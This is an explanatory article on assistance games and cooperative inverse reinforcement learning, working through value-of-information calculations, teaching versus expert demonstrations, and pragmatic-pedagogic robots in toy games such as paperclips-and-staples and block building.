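# Information value of human actions in assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

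## How a robot learns what a person wants, and what one human choice is worth

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing at the start what that person wants. The two players share the person's objective, but the machine has to infer it from what the person does. The literature calls the machine "the robot" even when it is only software. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which researchers also call CIRL, after the paper's title.

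People are bad at writing down what they want, and the model addresses this problem. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. A robot that is unsure of its objective, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it, has a reason to watch before it acts. But it also has a reason to get on with the job. These reasons conflict whenever the robot could do something that the person would otherwise have done. If the robot takes over, the work may go faster or better, but the robot never learns what the person's choice would have shown. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a single human choice is worth as evidence, which can be calculated.

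### From behaviour to preferences

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring the reward function from a person's behaviour. Early methods assumed that the person always acts optimally, so they kept only the reward functions under which every observed action was optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions usually meet this condition. The assumption also makes these methods brittle, because a single mistake by the person permanently rules out the true reward function.

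Both problems ease if the robot works with probabilities and allows for mistakes. Write θ for the reward parameter, the hidden quantity that fixes what the person wants. The usual model of the person, the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, gives the probability of action a in situation s as

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that follows from taking action a and acting well afterwards, if θ is the truth. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person settles on the best action every time. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as the model behind most Bayesian work on IRL. With two actions whose values differ by 1, a β of about 2.2 makes the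 person choose correctly 90% of the time.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula from the assumption that people settle for good enough options. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Of all the choice patterns with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond what we know. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. This justifies the formula as a default, but it is not evidence that people err this way, and someone with a steady bias, who keeps making the same mistake, does not.

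Given a model of the person, Bayes' rule does the rest. The robot starts with a prior P(θ), sees action a, and revises:

P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, θ) · P(θ)

The result is the robot's belief, which becomes the prior for the next observation. A moderate amount of noise in the person's choices helps the robot learn, because a perfectly rational person's choice reveals only which option ranks first. A noisily rational person often picks the worse option when two options are close in value and rarely does when they are far apart, so over many choices the robot can use the rate of these mistakes to estimate how strongly the person prefers one option to the other.

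### Pressing the switch, and leaving it alone

The formula needs a list of the options that the person chose from, and this list is central to Jeon and colleagues' account. They treat all kinds of human behaviour as a "reward-rational choice", an approximately rational pick from a set of options that may never have been stated. To interpret a piece of behaviour, the robot needs the set and a "grounding", which maps each option to a course of robot behaviour that the robot can score.

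When a person switches a robot off, the set of options is pressing the switch and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was about to complete. The robot can infer from the press that the person prefers the first path to the second, and it can apply the noisily rational formula to the pair.

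Doing nothing then counts as evidence too. Suppose that carrying on is worth 1 more than stopping under one hypothesis and 1 less under a rival hypothesis. With β at 2.2, a person lets the robot run with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, so each choice not to intervene multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by nine. Turning down an offer of help is evidence in the same way. These inferences assume that the person was watching and could have stepped in. If the person has left the room, a robot that treats their inaction as approval will become very sure of something false. Jeon and colleagues name a wrong guess about the option set as a major concern for the whole approach.

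They also ran a simulation to test what a robot can learn from the options a person doesn't use. A robot crossed a grid towards a goal, with lava in the way, and a simulated person could either correct its path or turn it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the person's best choice was to turn the robot off. A robot that took account of the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the use of the off switch. In another layout, the person corrected the path, and the robot inferred from the unused switch that reaching the goal mattered. Taking account of unused options helped more when the person chose more carefully between the two kinds of feedback. When the person chose between them at random but the robot assumed the choice was careful, its beliefs were badly wrong and its losses were high.

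### The game

IRL on its own leaves the robot a spectator. It also invites a silly mistake, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with coffee: a robot that watches people in the morning and adopts their reward function will want coffee for itself. An assistance game fixes the robot's objective from the start as the person's reward, and leaves the robot uncertain about what that reward is. Formally, the game is a tuple

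M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of world states, which both players see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P₀ is the distribution from which chance draws the first state and θ.
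- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, receive the same reward and see each other's action. The robot's policy takes states and actions as input but not rewards, so the robot cannot work out θ directly from the rewards. The game's definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn. When they do, it is because this raises their shared reward.

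*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper on solving assistance games at scale, says that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, rather than predict or replace them as autocomplete tools for programmers do.

The definition assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It argues that if some human values are incommensurable, with no common scale on which to trade them off, then no true reward function exists, and a robot that is unsure which one a person has is wrong to assume there is one. The objection affects how far the results apply to people, but not the mathematics of the game, which stipulates θ. A robot whose Θ contains only reward functions will grow confident in one of them even if the person has none.

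### Why a belief is enough

In principle, the robot's best move could depend on everything that has happened so far. Cooperative games are even harder to solve when several players have private information, because each player must track what the others know, what they think that player knows, and so on. The time needed to solve such games can grow doubly exponentially with their size. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is what the person wants, which the person knows and the robot doesn't.

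Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for one agent, an imaginary coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, a table that lists an action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and plans using a probability distribution over it. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S|·|Θ| possible values, and the human's action is the observation.

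Hadfield-Menell's proof in the thesis that nothing is lost shows that the two players and the coordinator can reproduce each other's plans. The players see everything the coordinator sees, so each can compute the coordinator's instructions and follow them. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing, at each point, the table that the human's policy implies there. Every plan in one problem therefore has an equivalent in the other that earns the same reward. An optimal plan in a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the robot's. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief.

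This result means that a human choice can influence the future only by directly affecting the world or by changing the robot's belief. If the change in belief would never alter what the robot does, the robot loses nothing by not observing the choice.

After the reduction, the coordinator must choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ|·|Aᴿ| combinations of table and robot action. With four actions per player, there are 64 combinations for two possible values of θ and 16,384 for six. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the factor exponential in |Θ|. Because the human knows θ, the planner can compute how a human with each θ would respond to any given robot plan, without searching through tables. Hadfield-Menell reports that exact planning time in a small cooking game with three possible recipes fell from about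 395 seconds to 0.11. The method also handles a noisily rational human, as long as that human's choices depend on values that take the robot's later responses into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to decide during the interaction.

The coordinator also represents an agreement that real players may never have made. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, drop that assumption and let both players learn over T rounds. θ may change from round to round, and the assistant moves after seeing the human's action, then sees the reward it earned. They compare the players' reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of that pair's reward, minus a loss that grows roughly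 as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the players share a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists think is false. The method needs a human who rarely changes habits and an assistant that adapts quickly.

### An action that pays twice

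A human action in an assistance game is valuable both for its direct result and for the information it gives the robot about what the human wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues see the tension between the two as the core difficulty of these games, because the action with the highest immediate reward may not be the most informative. A human who knows the robot is watching may teach it by giving up some immediate reward to choose a more informative action.

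For the robot, a takeover forfeits both payments and puts its own result in place of the first. Comparing the direct results is easy. Pricing the second payment takes a concept from decision theory, the value of information: the expected gain from seeing a piece of evidence before deciding, compared with deciding now. In symbols, for evidence o and decision d with payoff U,

value of information = E[max over d of E(U | o)] − max over d of E(U)

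*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes several ways to express the gain, including expected money, expected utility and the highest price one should pay for the evidence. These differences do not matter when payoffs add up, as they do below. Free evidence never has negative value under this definition, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. A related proof for the off-switch game, a model of a robot that a person can shut down, shows that leaving the decision to a rational person never has negative value either.

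### Two options, one person, one robot

In an example constructed for this text, there are two options, A and B. The same one is right in every round and yields a payoff of 1 whenever it is chosen, while the other yields nothing. In each round, either the person or the robot chooses, and that choice is final. The person picks the right option 90% of the time, with independent errors across rounds. The robot never sees a payoff, so the person's choices are its only evidence of which option is right.

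Suppose first that the robot is 60% sure of A. If it acts alone it picks A and expects 0.6. If it lets the person choose, the expected payoff is 0.9, whichever option is right. Bayes' rule confirms that the robot should follow the person's lead. After seeing the person pick B, its belief in A is

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.143

so it would now choose B as well. The choice is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to a robot that sees it before deciding.

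If the robot starts out 95% sure of A and the person chooses B, the same rule lowers the probability of A to 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.679, so A is still more likely than B.

| Belief in A before | Person picks | Probability of that pick | Belief in A after | Robot's better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | A | 0.58 | 0.931 | A |
| 0.60 | B | 0.42 | 0.143 | B |
| 0.95 | A | 0.86 | 0.994 | A |
| 0.95 | B | 0.14 | 0.679 | A |

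In the last two rows the robot picks A whatever it sees, so one look is worth nothing. A look is worth 0.9 minus the robot's belief when that belief is between 0.5 and 0.9, and nothing above 0.9, which is the person's own reliability. At a belief of 0.95, letting the person choose would also lower the expected payoff in that round by 0.05, because the person is right less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that values one look at a time therefore chooses for itself. It then sees neither payoffs nor human choices, so its belief stays at 0.95 and it picks A in every later round, even in the one case out of twenty where A is the wrong choice.

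The person's choice was still informative when measured in bits. Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another, is 0.51 bits when the robot is 60% sure and 0.12 bits when it is 95% sure. Those 0.12 bits are about 40% of the robot's remaining uncertainty, but they have no value for its next decision. Jeon and colleagues suggest using mutual information to guide which kind of feedback a robot should ask for next. That makes sense for a robot whose job is to learn the reward, but it can mislead one that has to decide whether waiting is worthwhile.

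The value of a small amount of information depends on the form it takes. Whitmeyer (2024) proves in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that even a very small amount has positive value if the evidence is of the most useful kind, and that small amounts are almost always worthless if it is of the least useful kind. In the example, a person who errs one time in ten spreads about 0.12 bits over many weak hints. An alarm that never sounds when A is right and sounds half the time when B is right carries about the same amount of information, but when it sounds the robot can be certain that B is right and switches to it, which raises the expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.975.

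Weak hints can add up, however, and a robot that looks ahead can exploit this. It can watch one round, then take over for good if the person picks A, or leave the remaining rounds to the person if they pick B.

- In the first round the robot gives up 0.95 for 0.9, a loss of 0.05.
- In each later round it earns 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.9 ≈ 0.855 + 0.126 = 0.981, a gain of 0.031 over taking over at once.

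With one later round, the net gain from watching is 0.031 − 0.05 = −0.019, and with two it is 0.062 − 0.05 = 0.012. Watching is therefore worthwhile if at least two rounds follow. If the second choice is an A, the belief returns to 0.95 and the robot can take over, which adds a little from the third round on but doesn't change the threshold. After a first A, watching again would sacrifice 0.094 to guard against an error with a probability of 0.006, and more than sixteen further rounds would have to follow before it could be worthwhile.

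One free look is worth zero, but two in a row are worth 0.031, because two Bs would change the robot's decision. The first look is therefore worth something only because a second may follow. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study the same irregularity in finding the best of several alternatives with a limited number of measurements. In that problem, it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely than to measure all of them a little. Similarly, according to *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), the promise of free information later can give an agent an incentive to gather more now.

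The gain from looking ahead depends on the person's errors being independent. If a person who misjudges the options once keeps misjudging them in the same way, a second choice of B adds no information. However often the person picks B, the robot keeps its belief in A at 0.679, and it loses 0.05 by spending a round watching.

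## Paperclips and staples: one small human turn before the robot takes over

In the example with options A and B, the person was trying only to pick the right option, not to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study what changes when the person does teach, using an assistance game with two phases called an apprenticeship game. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone, with nobody to correct it.

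The example has one turn in each phase. The human wants office supplies and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. It starts with a uniform prior over θ.

### Acting on an average

Once the human has had her turn, the robot will get no more evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in this position it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. In the example this follows from one line of algebra. If the robot makes p paperclips and q staples, its expected reward is

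E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = θ̄p + (1 − θ̄)q

where θ̄ is the mean, so it makes no difference whether the belief around the mean is narrow or wide. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples then has a uniform belief between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6. It expects 90 × 5/6 = 75 from making only staples, 50 from making both and 15 from making only paperclips.

The shortcut works only if the reward is linear in θ (otherwise the robot has to average the reward functions themselves) and the robot will see no more human choices. If more choices were coming, the spread of the robot's belief would matter too, because a later choice can change a wide belief more than a narrow one.

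Before the human's turn, the mean of θ is 0.5. Making 90 of one product therefore earns 45 on average, while making 50 of each earns 50 whatever θ is, so a robot that has learned nothing makes 50 of each.

### Giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1

Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert demonstration, in which the human does what is best on her own turn as though there were no robot. In the example, an expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes she is an expert should respond to two staples by making 90 staples, to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

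If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, while one paperclip and one staple are worth 1 together, so an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

To find out when this pays, add the two turns together. Given how the robot responds, the human is really choosing between three totals:

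- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- 51 of each, worth 51
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

The first two are equal when 1 − θ = 51/92, or θ = 41/92 (about 0.446). The last two are equal when θ = 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these thresholds, she should make one of each.

This example proves the paper's theorem about demonstrations: in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a robot that expects an expert is not to behave like one. The robot's false assumption does no harm here. If θ is 0.49 and the robot sees one of each, it wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 but still makes the right products. It would respond the same way if it knew about the new thresholds, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

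The theorem only establishes that such games exist, and in this one the average benefit is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total reward is 69.00 with expert demonstrations and 69.27 with the improved ones. The two rules differ only when θ falls between the thresholds, which happens about 11% of the time, and the average gain there is 2.5.

The improvement looks much bigger when measured in bits. An expert's choice carries one bit of information about θ, and a choice made with the new thresholds carries about 1.39. The first bit raises the average value of the robot's turn from 50 to 67.5, and the other 0.39 bits raise it to 67.78. Telling the robot θ exactly would add less than a thousandth to that, because the robot has only three options and one human choice among three is enough to identify the right one almost every time.

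### If the robot could take her turn too

The rules of the game reserve the first turn for the human. The following calculation considers what happens if the robot can take that turn as well, because it makes 90 or 100 items where she makes two. The calculation extends the example and does not come from the 2016 paper. It keeps the uniform prior, assumes that the robot never sees a reward, and lets n robot turns follow the first one.

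If the robot takes over at once, it learns nothing and makes 50 of each every time, for a total of 50(n + 1). If the human keeps her turn, the robot repeats its response to her choice n times. Two staples then lead to a total of (2 + 90n)(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 1 + 50n. These are equal at

a = (1 + 40n) / (2 + 90n)

which is 41/92 when n is 1, as before. The upper threshold is 1 − a. Averaging over the uniform prior gives the expected total when she keeps her turn:

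V(n) = 2(2 + 90n)(a − a²/2) + (1 + 50n)(1 − 2a)

The first term covers the two outer ranges of θ, where she makes two of the same thing, and the second covers the middle.

| Later robot turns | She makes one of each between | Total if the robot takes her turn | Total if she keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41/92 and 51/92 | 100 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 81/182 and 101/182 | 150 | 137.0 |
| 3 | 121/272 and 151/272 | 200 | 204.8 |

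The robot should take over when there are one or two later turns, but wait when there are three. The thresholds hardly change, so they explain little of this reversal. Leaving the turn to the human loses about 48.5 once, because her two items are worth about 1.5 on average and the robot's would have been worth 50. On every later turn, an informed robot earns about 67.8, compared with 50 for an uninformed one. At a gain of 17.8 per turn, it takes three later turns to make up the loss.

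The result of this comparison depends on the setting. If the turns went on forever and each was worth a fixed fraction of the one before, keeping the human's turn would be better once that fraction exceeded about 0.73. If only one robot turn followed, she would have to make at least 44 items, rather than two, for keeping her turn to be better. A robot that already knows θ is below 4/9 gains nothing from her choice, however many turns follow, because making 90 staples is best for every such θ.

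The most important assumption is that the robot sees no reward. A robot that did see it would learn nothing from making 50 of each, because the reward is 50 for every θ. But if it spent its first turn making 90 paperclips, it would receive 90θ and could calculate θ exactly. That experiment would earn 45 on average, against about 1.5 for the human's turn, and leave the robot just as well informed. In the table, the human's choice is worth waiting for only because the robot can't learn the same thing while giving up less reward.

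### Showing a robot around a map

The office-supply game is small enough to solve by hand. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate method for a human to choose a good demonstration, and tested it in simulation on a grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time while the robot watched, then the robot took over. The reward at each place was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one spot and fading with distance. Both players knew where the spots were, but only the human knew the weights, θ, which could be positive or negative.

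The robot used a standard IRL method that looks for behaviour with the same feature totals as the demonstration. An instructive human can exploit this. She first works out the feature totals to expect from good behaviour under the true θ, written φ_θ, and then picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first part is the reward she collects on the way, and the second is a penalty for feature totals that would mislead the robot. The number η sets the balance between them, and the experimenters tuned it beforehand. Ideally the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses, but calculating that loss takes a lot of computation, so they used the distance between feature totals instead.

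One of the maps has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The instructive human visits both, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map is much more accurate.

The main experiment drew 500 sets of weights at random and ran both kinds of demonstration on each. It used three measures: the robot's regret, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the paths those rewards would produce. The difference between paths was measured as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Lower is better for all three.

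| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and by a much larger margin than in the office-supply game. That makes sense, since a path can carry much more information than a choice among three options, and the robot makes many more decisions based on it. With 10 features, the inferred rewards were still almost as far from the truth as before, yet regret fell by nearly three quarters. The demonstration had corrected the errors that affected the robot's behaviour, but few of the others.

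The two accounts of this experiment differ on whether teaching helps more with 3 features or with 10. The 2016 paper says the gap is especially large with 10 features because there is more to learn. Hadfield-Menell later found a larger gap with 3 features on the second and third measures, and took this as a sign that 3 features are easier to teach. The table supports the later reading, since the gap in regret is about the same in both cases (11.1 and 11.8) and the other two gaps are clearly larger with 3 features.

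In a follow-up, the robot's regret was lowest when it assumed that the human teacher had an intermediate level of rationality, set by the parameter β in the noisily rational model. A robot that expects nearly random behaviour learns almost nothing from her path. If it instead expects perfect rationality, many values of θ predict exactly the same path, so she cannot show it which one is true. When the robot assumes some noise, she can use small differences between paths as signals.

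*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from grid worlds, with demonstrators who ranged from random to optimal. When the method had few demonstrations, it did best if it assumed that the demonstrators were less rational than they really were. The explanation may differ, since these demonstrators were not teaching or otherwise adapting to the learner. Still, both results count against setting β as high as possible, even for a demonstrator who makes few mistakes.

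### Whether people teach like this

The humans in the navigation experiment were programs that knew the robot's learning method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such systems to gradually move to demonstrations that teach quickly. They also warn that a designer who assumes users will give expert demonstrations is making a wrong assumption about them, which is a familiar source of software bugs.

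People who are new to robots don't seem to teach them well on their own, but they can learn to. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first used scripted demonstrations in simulation to test what helps a robot learn to grasp an object or insert a peg. Although every demonstration completed the task, the trained robot's success rate was on average 70 percentage points lower when the demonstrations varied in path, grip angle or timing than when they were consistent.

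They then trained 10 novices with a headset that displayed a path to follow, the right grip and a speed limit. Another 10 practised just as often without these cues. Both groups then gave new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's demonstrations. Policies from the group trained with cues had success rates 63 percentage points higher on simple block tasks and 55 points higher on a longer one. When the same people returned two months later, with no refresher, that group's policies were still ahead by 24 points at reaching around an obstacle and 39 points at handling fruit.

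These robots learned to copy movements and did not infer a reward, so the study does not test the theorem. It shows, with 20 people and real hardware, that doing a task well and demonstrating it well are different skills. The novices who practised without cues had made 90 extra demonstrations. Every recorded demonstration in both groups worked when replayed on the robot, yet the policies learned far less from those novices' demonstrations. The drift towards good teaching that the 2016 paper expects may therefore need feedback about what the robot has learned.

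### Agreeing on what a choice means

A human who teaches relies on the robot to interpret her choice as she intended. In the office-supply game, both the obvious interpretation and its opposite work. To extend the example further, suppose two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If both players follow this code, neither gains by abandoning it alone, because her two items matter so little next to the robot's 90. With thresholds adjusted to the new code, they earn 68.3 on average, slightly less than the 69.3 they earn with the natural code.

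If the human uses the natural code and the robot uses the reversed one, the average total falls to 24.8. A robot that ignored her and made 50 of each would average 51.5, about twice as much. Free evidence can therefore have negative value if the robot decodes it wrongly.

Hadfield-Menell also proves that two strategies can be best responses to each other and still earn less than another pair would. In his example, the human demonstrates in a place where lava makes no difference, and the robot must later choose between a place with lava and one without. The human either likes lava or dislikes it just as much, and has several equally good paths to demonstrate. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If they have agreed that one path means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad",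 the robot always chooses correctly, and the human loses nothing by signaling. But the opposite agreement would work equally well, and the robot can't tell from the demonstration which one the human has in mind.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal human, who just does the task, with a pedagogic one, who acts partly to inform the robot. It proves that in any game with shared payoffs, a mismatched pair does better when a pedagogic human works with a robot that takes her actions literally than when a literal human works with a robot that expects to be taught. In the office-supply game, the first pair scores 69.27 and the second 69.00. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes an optimal pair as one in which the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching, as in the block-building game below.

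Planning with an imaginary coordinator assumes that someone can program both players. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible with people, though they think the solutions could help train better teachers. They leave open how a person and a robot, acting independently, would settle on matching strategies, a problem they call equilibrium acquisition.

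## Block building: when a confident robot can no longer be corrected by the person's moves

The office-supply robot started with no view about θ, so one choice by the human was enough to lead it to the right action. A robot that starts fairly sure of the wrong answer is harder to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac describe a small building game in which the robot applies Bayes' rule to the standard model of the person and still builds the wrong thing whatever she does. They call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the person can't correct it through her moves.

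The person and the robot take turns placing blocks, and four blocks complete a shape. She wants either an L or a wide shape, and only she knows which. The robot learns nothing from her first block, because both shapes need it and she doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. The robot puts the second block on top, which also fits both shapes. Each player then has one block left, to place at the side or on top. The L needs one in each place, and the wide shape needs both at the side. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores -1.

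| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

### The most that one move can reveal

Suppose the robot reads her literally, as someone who builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, the side is her only good move. If she wants the L, both moves are equally good, and the noisily rational model has her choose each half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. If the robot takes her to be perfectly reliable and sees her place a block at the side, its new belief in the wide shape is

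b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A robot learns less from a move if it expects the person to make mistakes. Raising β in the robot's model makes it expect fewer mistakes, which can bring its belief up to the ceiling but not past it. A prior of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.67, and a prior of 0.2 to at most 0.33.

The robot places the last block to suit the likelier shape, so the person needs to push its belief above one half. The ceiling allows this only if b is above 1/3. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, the game can go two ways:

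- She places her block at the side. The robot still thinks the L is likelier and puts its block on top, which completes the L.
- She places her block on top. The robot is now certain that she wants the L and puts its block at the side, which also completes the L.

If she wanted the wide shape, she gets 0 instead of 2. In the earlier example with options A and B, a robot that was 95% sure did the same thing whatever the person chose, whereas this robot responds to her move in a way that cancels her choice.

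The same problem arises whenever every good move for one goal is also a good move for another. If the true goal has k equally good moves, and all of them are among the m equally good moves for the rival goal, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When k equals m, her move doesn't change the robot's belief, as with the first block. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton thesis, had proved a ceiling of this kind a few months earlier.

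If the robot's confidence is justified, the average loss is modest. With b at 0.2, the robot always builds the L and is right in four games out of five, so it earns an average of 1.6 out of a possible 2. But all of the loss falls in the games where the robot started out wrong, which is when the person most needs to be able to correct it.

### Reading her as someone who expects to be read

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that reasons through a short chain of imagined players, each responding to the one before:

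- H0 is a person who ignores the robot and builds as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that reads her as H0, which makes it the literal robot above.
- H2 is a person who expects to work with R1 and chooses her move with its response in mind.
- R3 is a robot that reads her as H2. Only R3 acts in the real game.

H2 is the pedagogic human and R3 the pragmatic robot. The chain works because H2 models R1 as noisily rational and so expects it to sometimes place its block badly. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for R1, after H2 places a block at the side, R1 assigns probability 1/3 to the wide shape and places its block at the side 34% of the time. After H2 places a block on top, R1 is certain of the L and places its block on top by mistake only 12% of the time. The table shows what H2 can expect from each move.

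| She wants | Expected reward from side | Expected reward from top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The two moves were equally good for a person building the L alone, but H2 does better to build it by placing her block on top, because R1 makes fewer mistakes when it is certain. A perfectly reliable H2 therefore places her block on top only if she wants the L, and at the side only if she wants the wide shape. R3 knows this, so as long as b wasn't zero, a single move makes it certain of her goal and it completes the right shape.

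The payoffs also imply that the person's move has no value as evidence for the robot's last decision, a point Lazarski and Fisac do not discuss. R3 puts its own block at the side in both cases, since the wide shape needs a second side block and an L with a new top block needs its first side block. A robot that always used the side, without looking at her move, would do just as well with H2. Her move determines the shape only through its direct effect on the structure. The literal robot did worse because it used her move as evidence for a choice that worked against her.

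### When one move settles everything

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this short chain gives an optimal solution to the whole game under two conditions. First, no move can be among the best for H2 under more than one goal. Second, signalling the goal with any of these best moves must leave the pair able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call games that meet both conditions action-separable.

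The first condition means that R3 knows the goal after one move, and the second means that the pair then earns the full-information reward. No pair of strategies can beat that, so this one is optimal, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A simple algorithm checks the conditions and finds the strategies without planning over future beliefs, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player.

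Many games fail the conditions. A person with only two moves can signal at most two goals, so a third goal has to share a move with one of the others. Lazarski and Fisac leave this case, where a move only narrows down the goals, for future work. The office-supply game also fails the second condition, because a human with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 on her own turn to inform the robot.

The result also assumes a person who never errs, and this assumption matters most when the robot is most confident. If b is 0.01, a person who wants the L gains only 0.017 by choosing the top, because R1 is nearly certain of the L after either move. With R1's β still at 1, the formulas imply that her own β must exceed about 270 before R3 will act on a side block, compared with about 2.7 at b = 0.2. If H2 imagines an R1 that never makes mistakes, R1 builds the L after either move, so she has no reason to prefer one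 move to the other and her choice no longer signals what she wants.

### Cooking without talking

The idea of pairing a person who teaches with a robot that expects to be taught goes back to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017). The paper draws on research into how people teach each other, where a learner gets more out of an example by assuming that the teacher chose it to be helpful. In its model, the person is noisily rational, and the values she compares include how each action affects the robot's belief. The robot assumes she chooses this way when it updates its belief. Because her choices and the robot's interpretation of them depend on each other, Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game to find a choice rule and an interpretation rule that are consistent with each other.

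In one simulated kitchen experiment, the person couldn't tell the robot what she wanted to cook. In one case, she wanted soup but the robot initially believed she wanted salad. On her second turn, she waited. A literal robot couldn't work out the recipe from that. A pragmatic robot inferred that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and switched to soup. Her actions were the same with both robots, which differed only in how they interpreted them.

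In a version with four recipes, a person with a β of 5 and a pragmatic robot cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. Even with a perfectly rational person, standard IRL reached 71%. When the person was very unreliable, with a β of 1, the two methods succeeded only 29% and 24% of the time.

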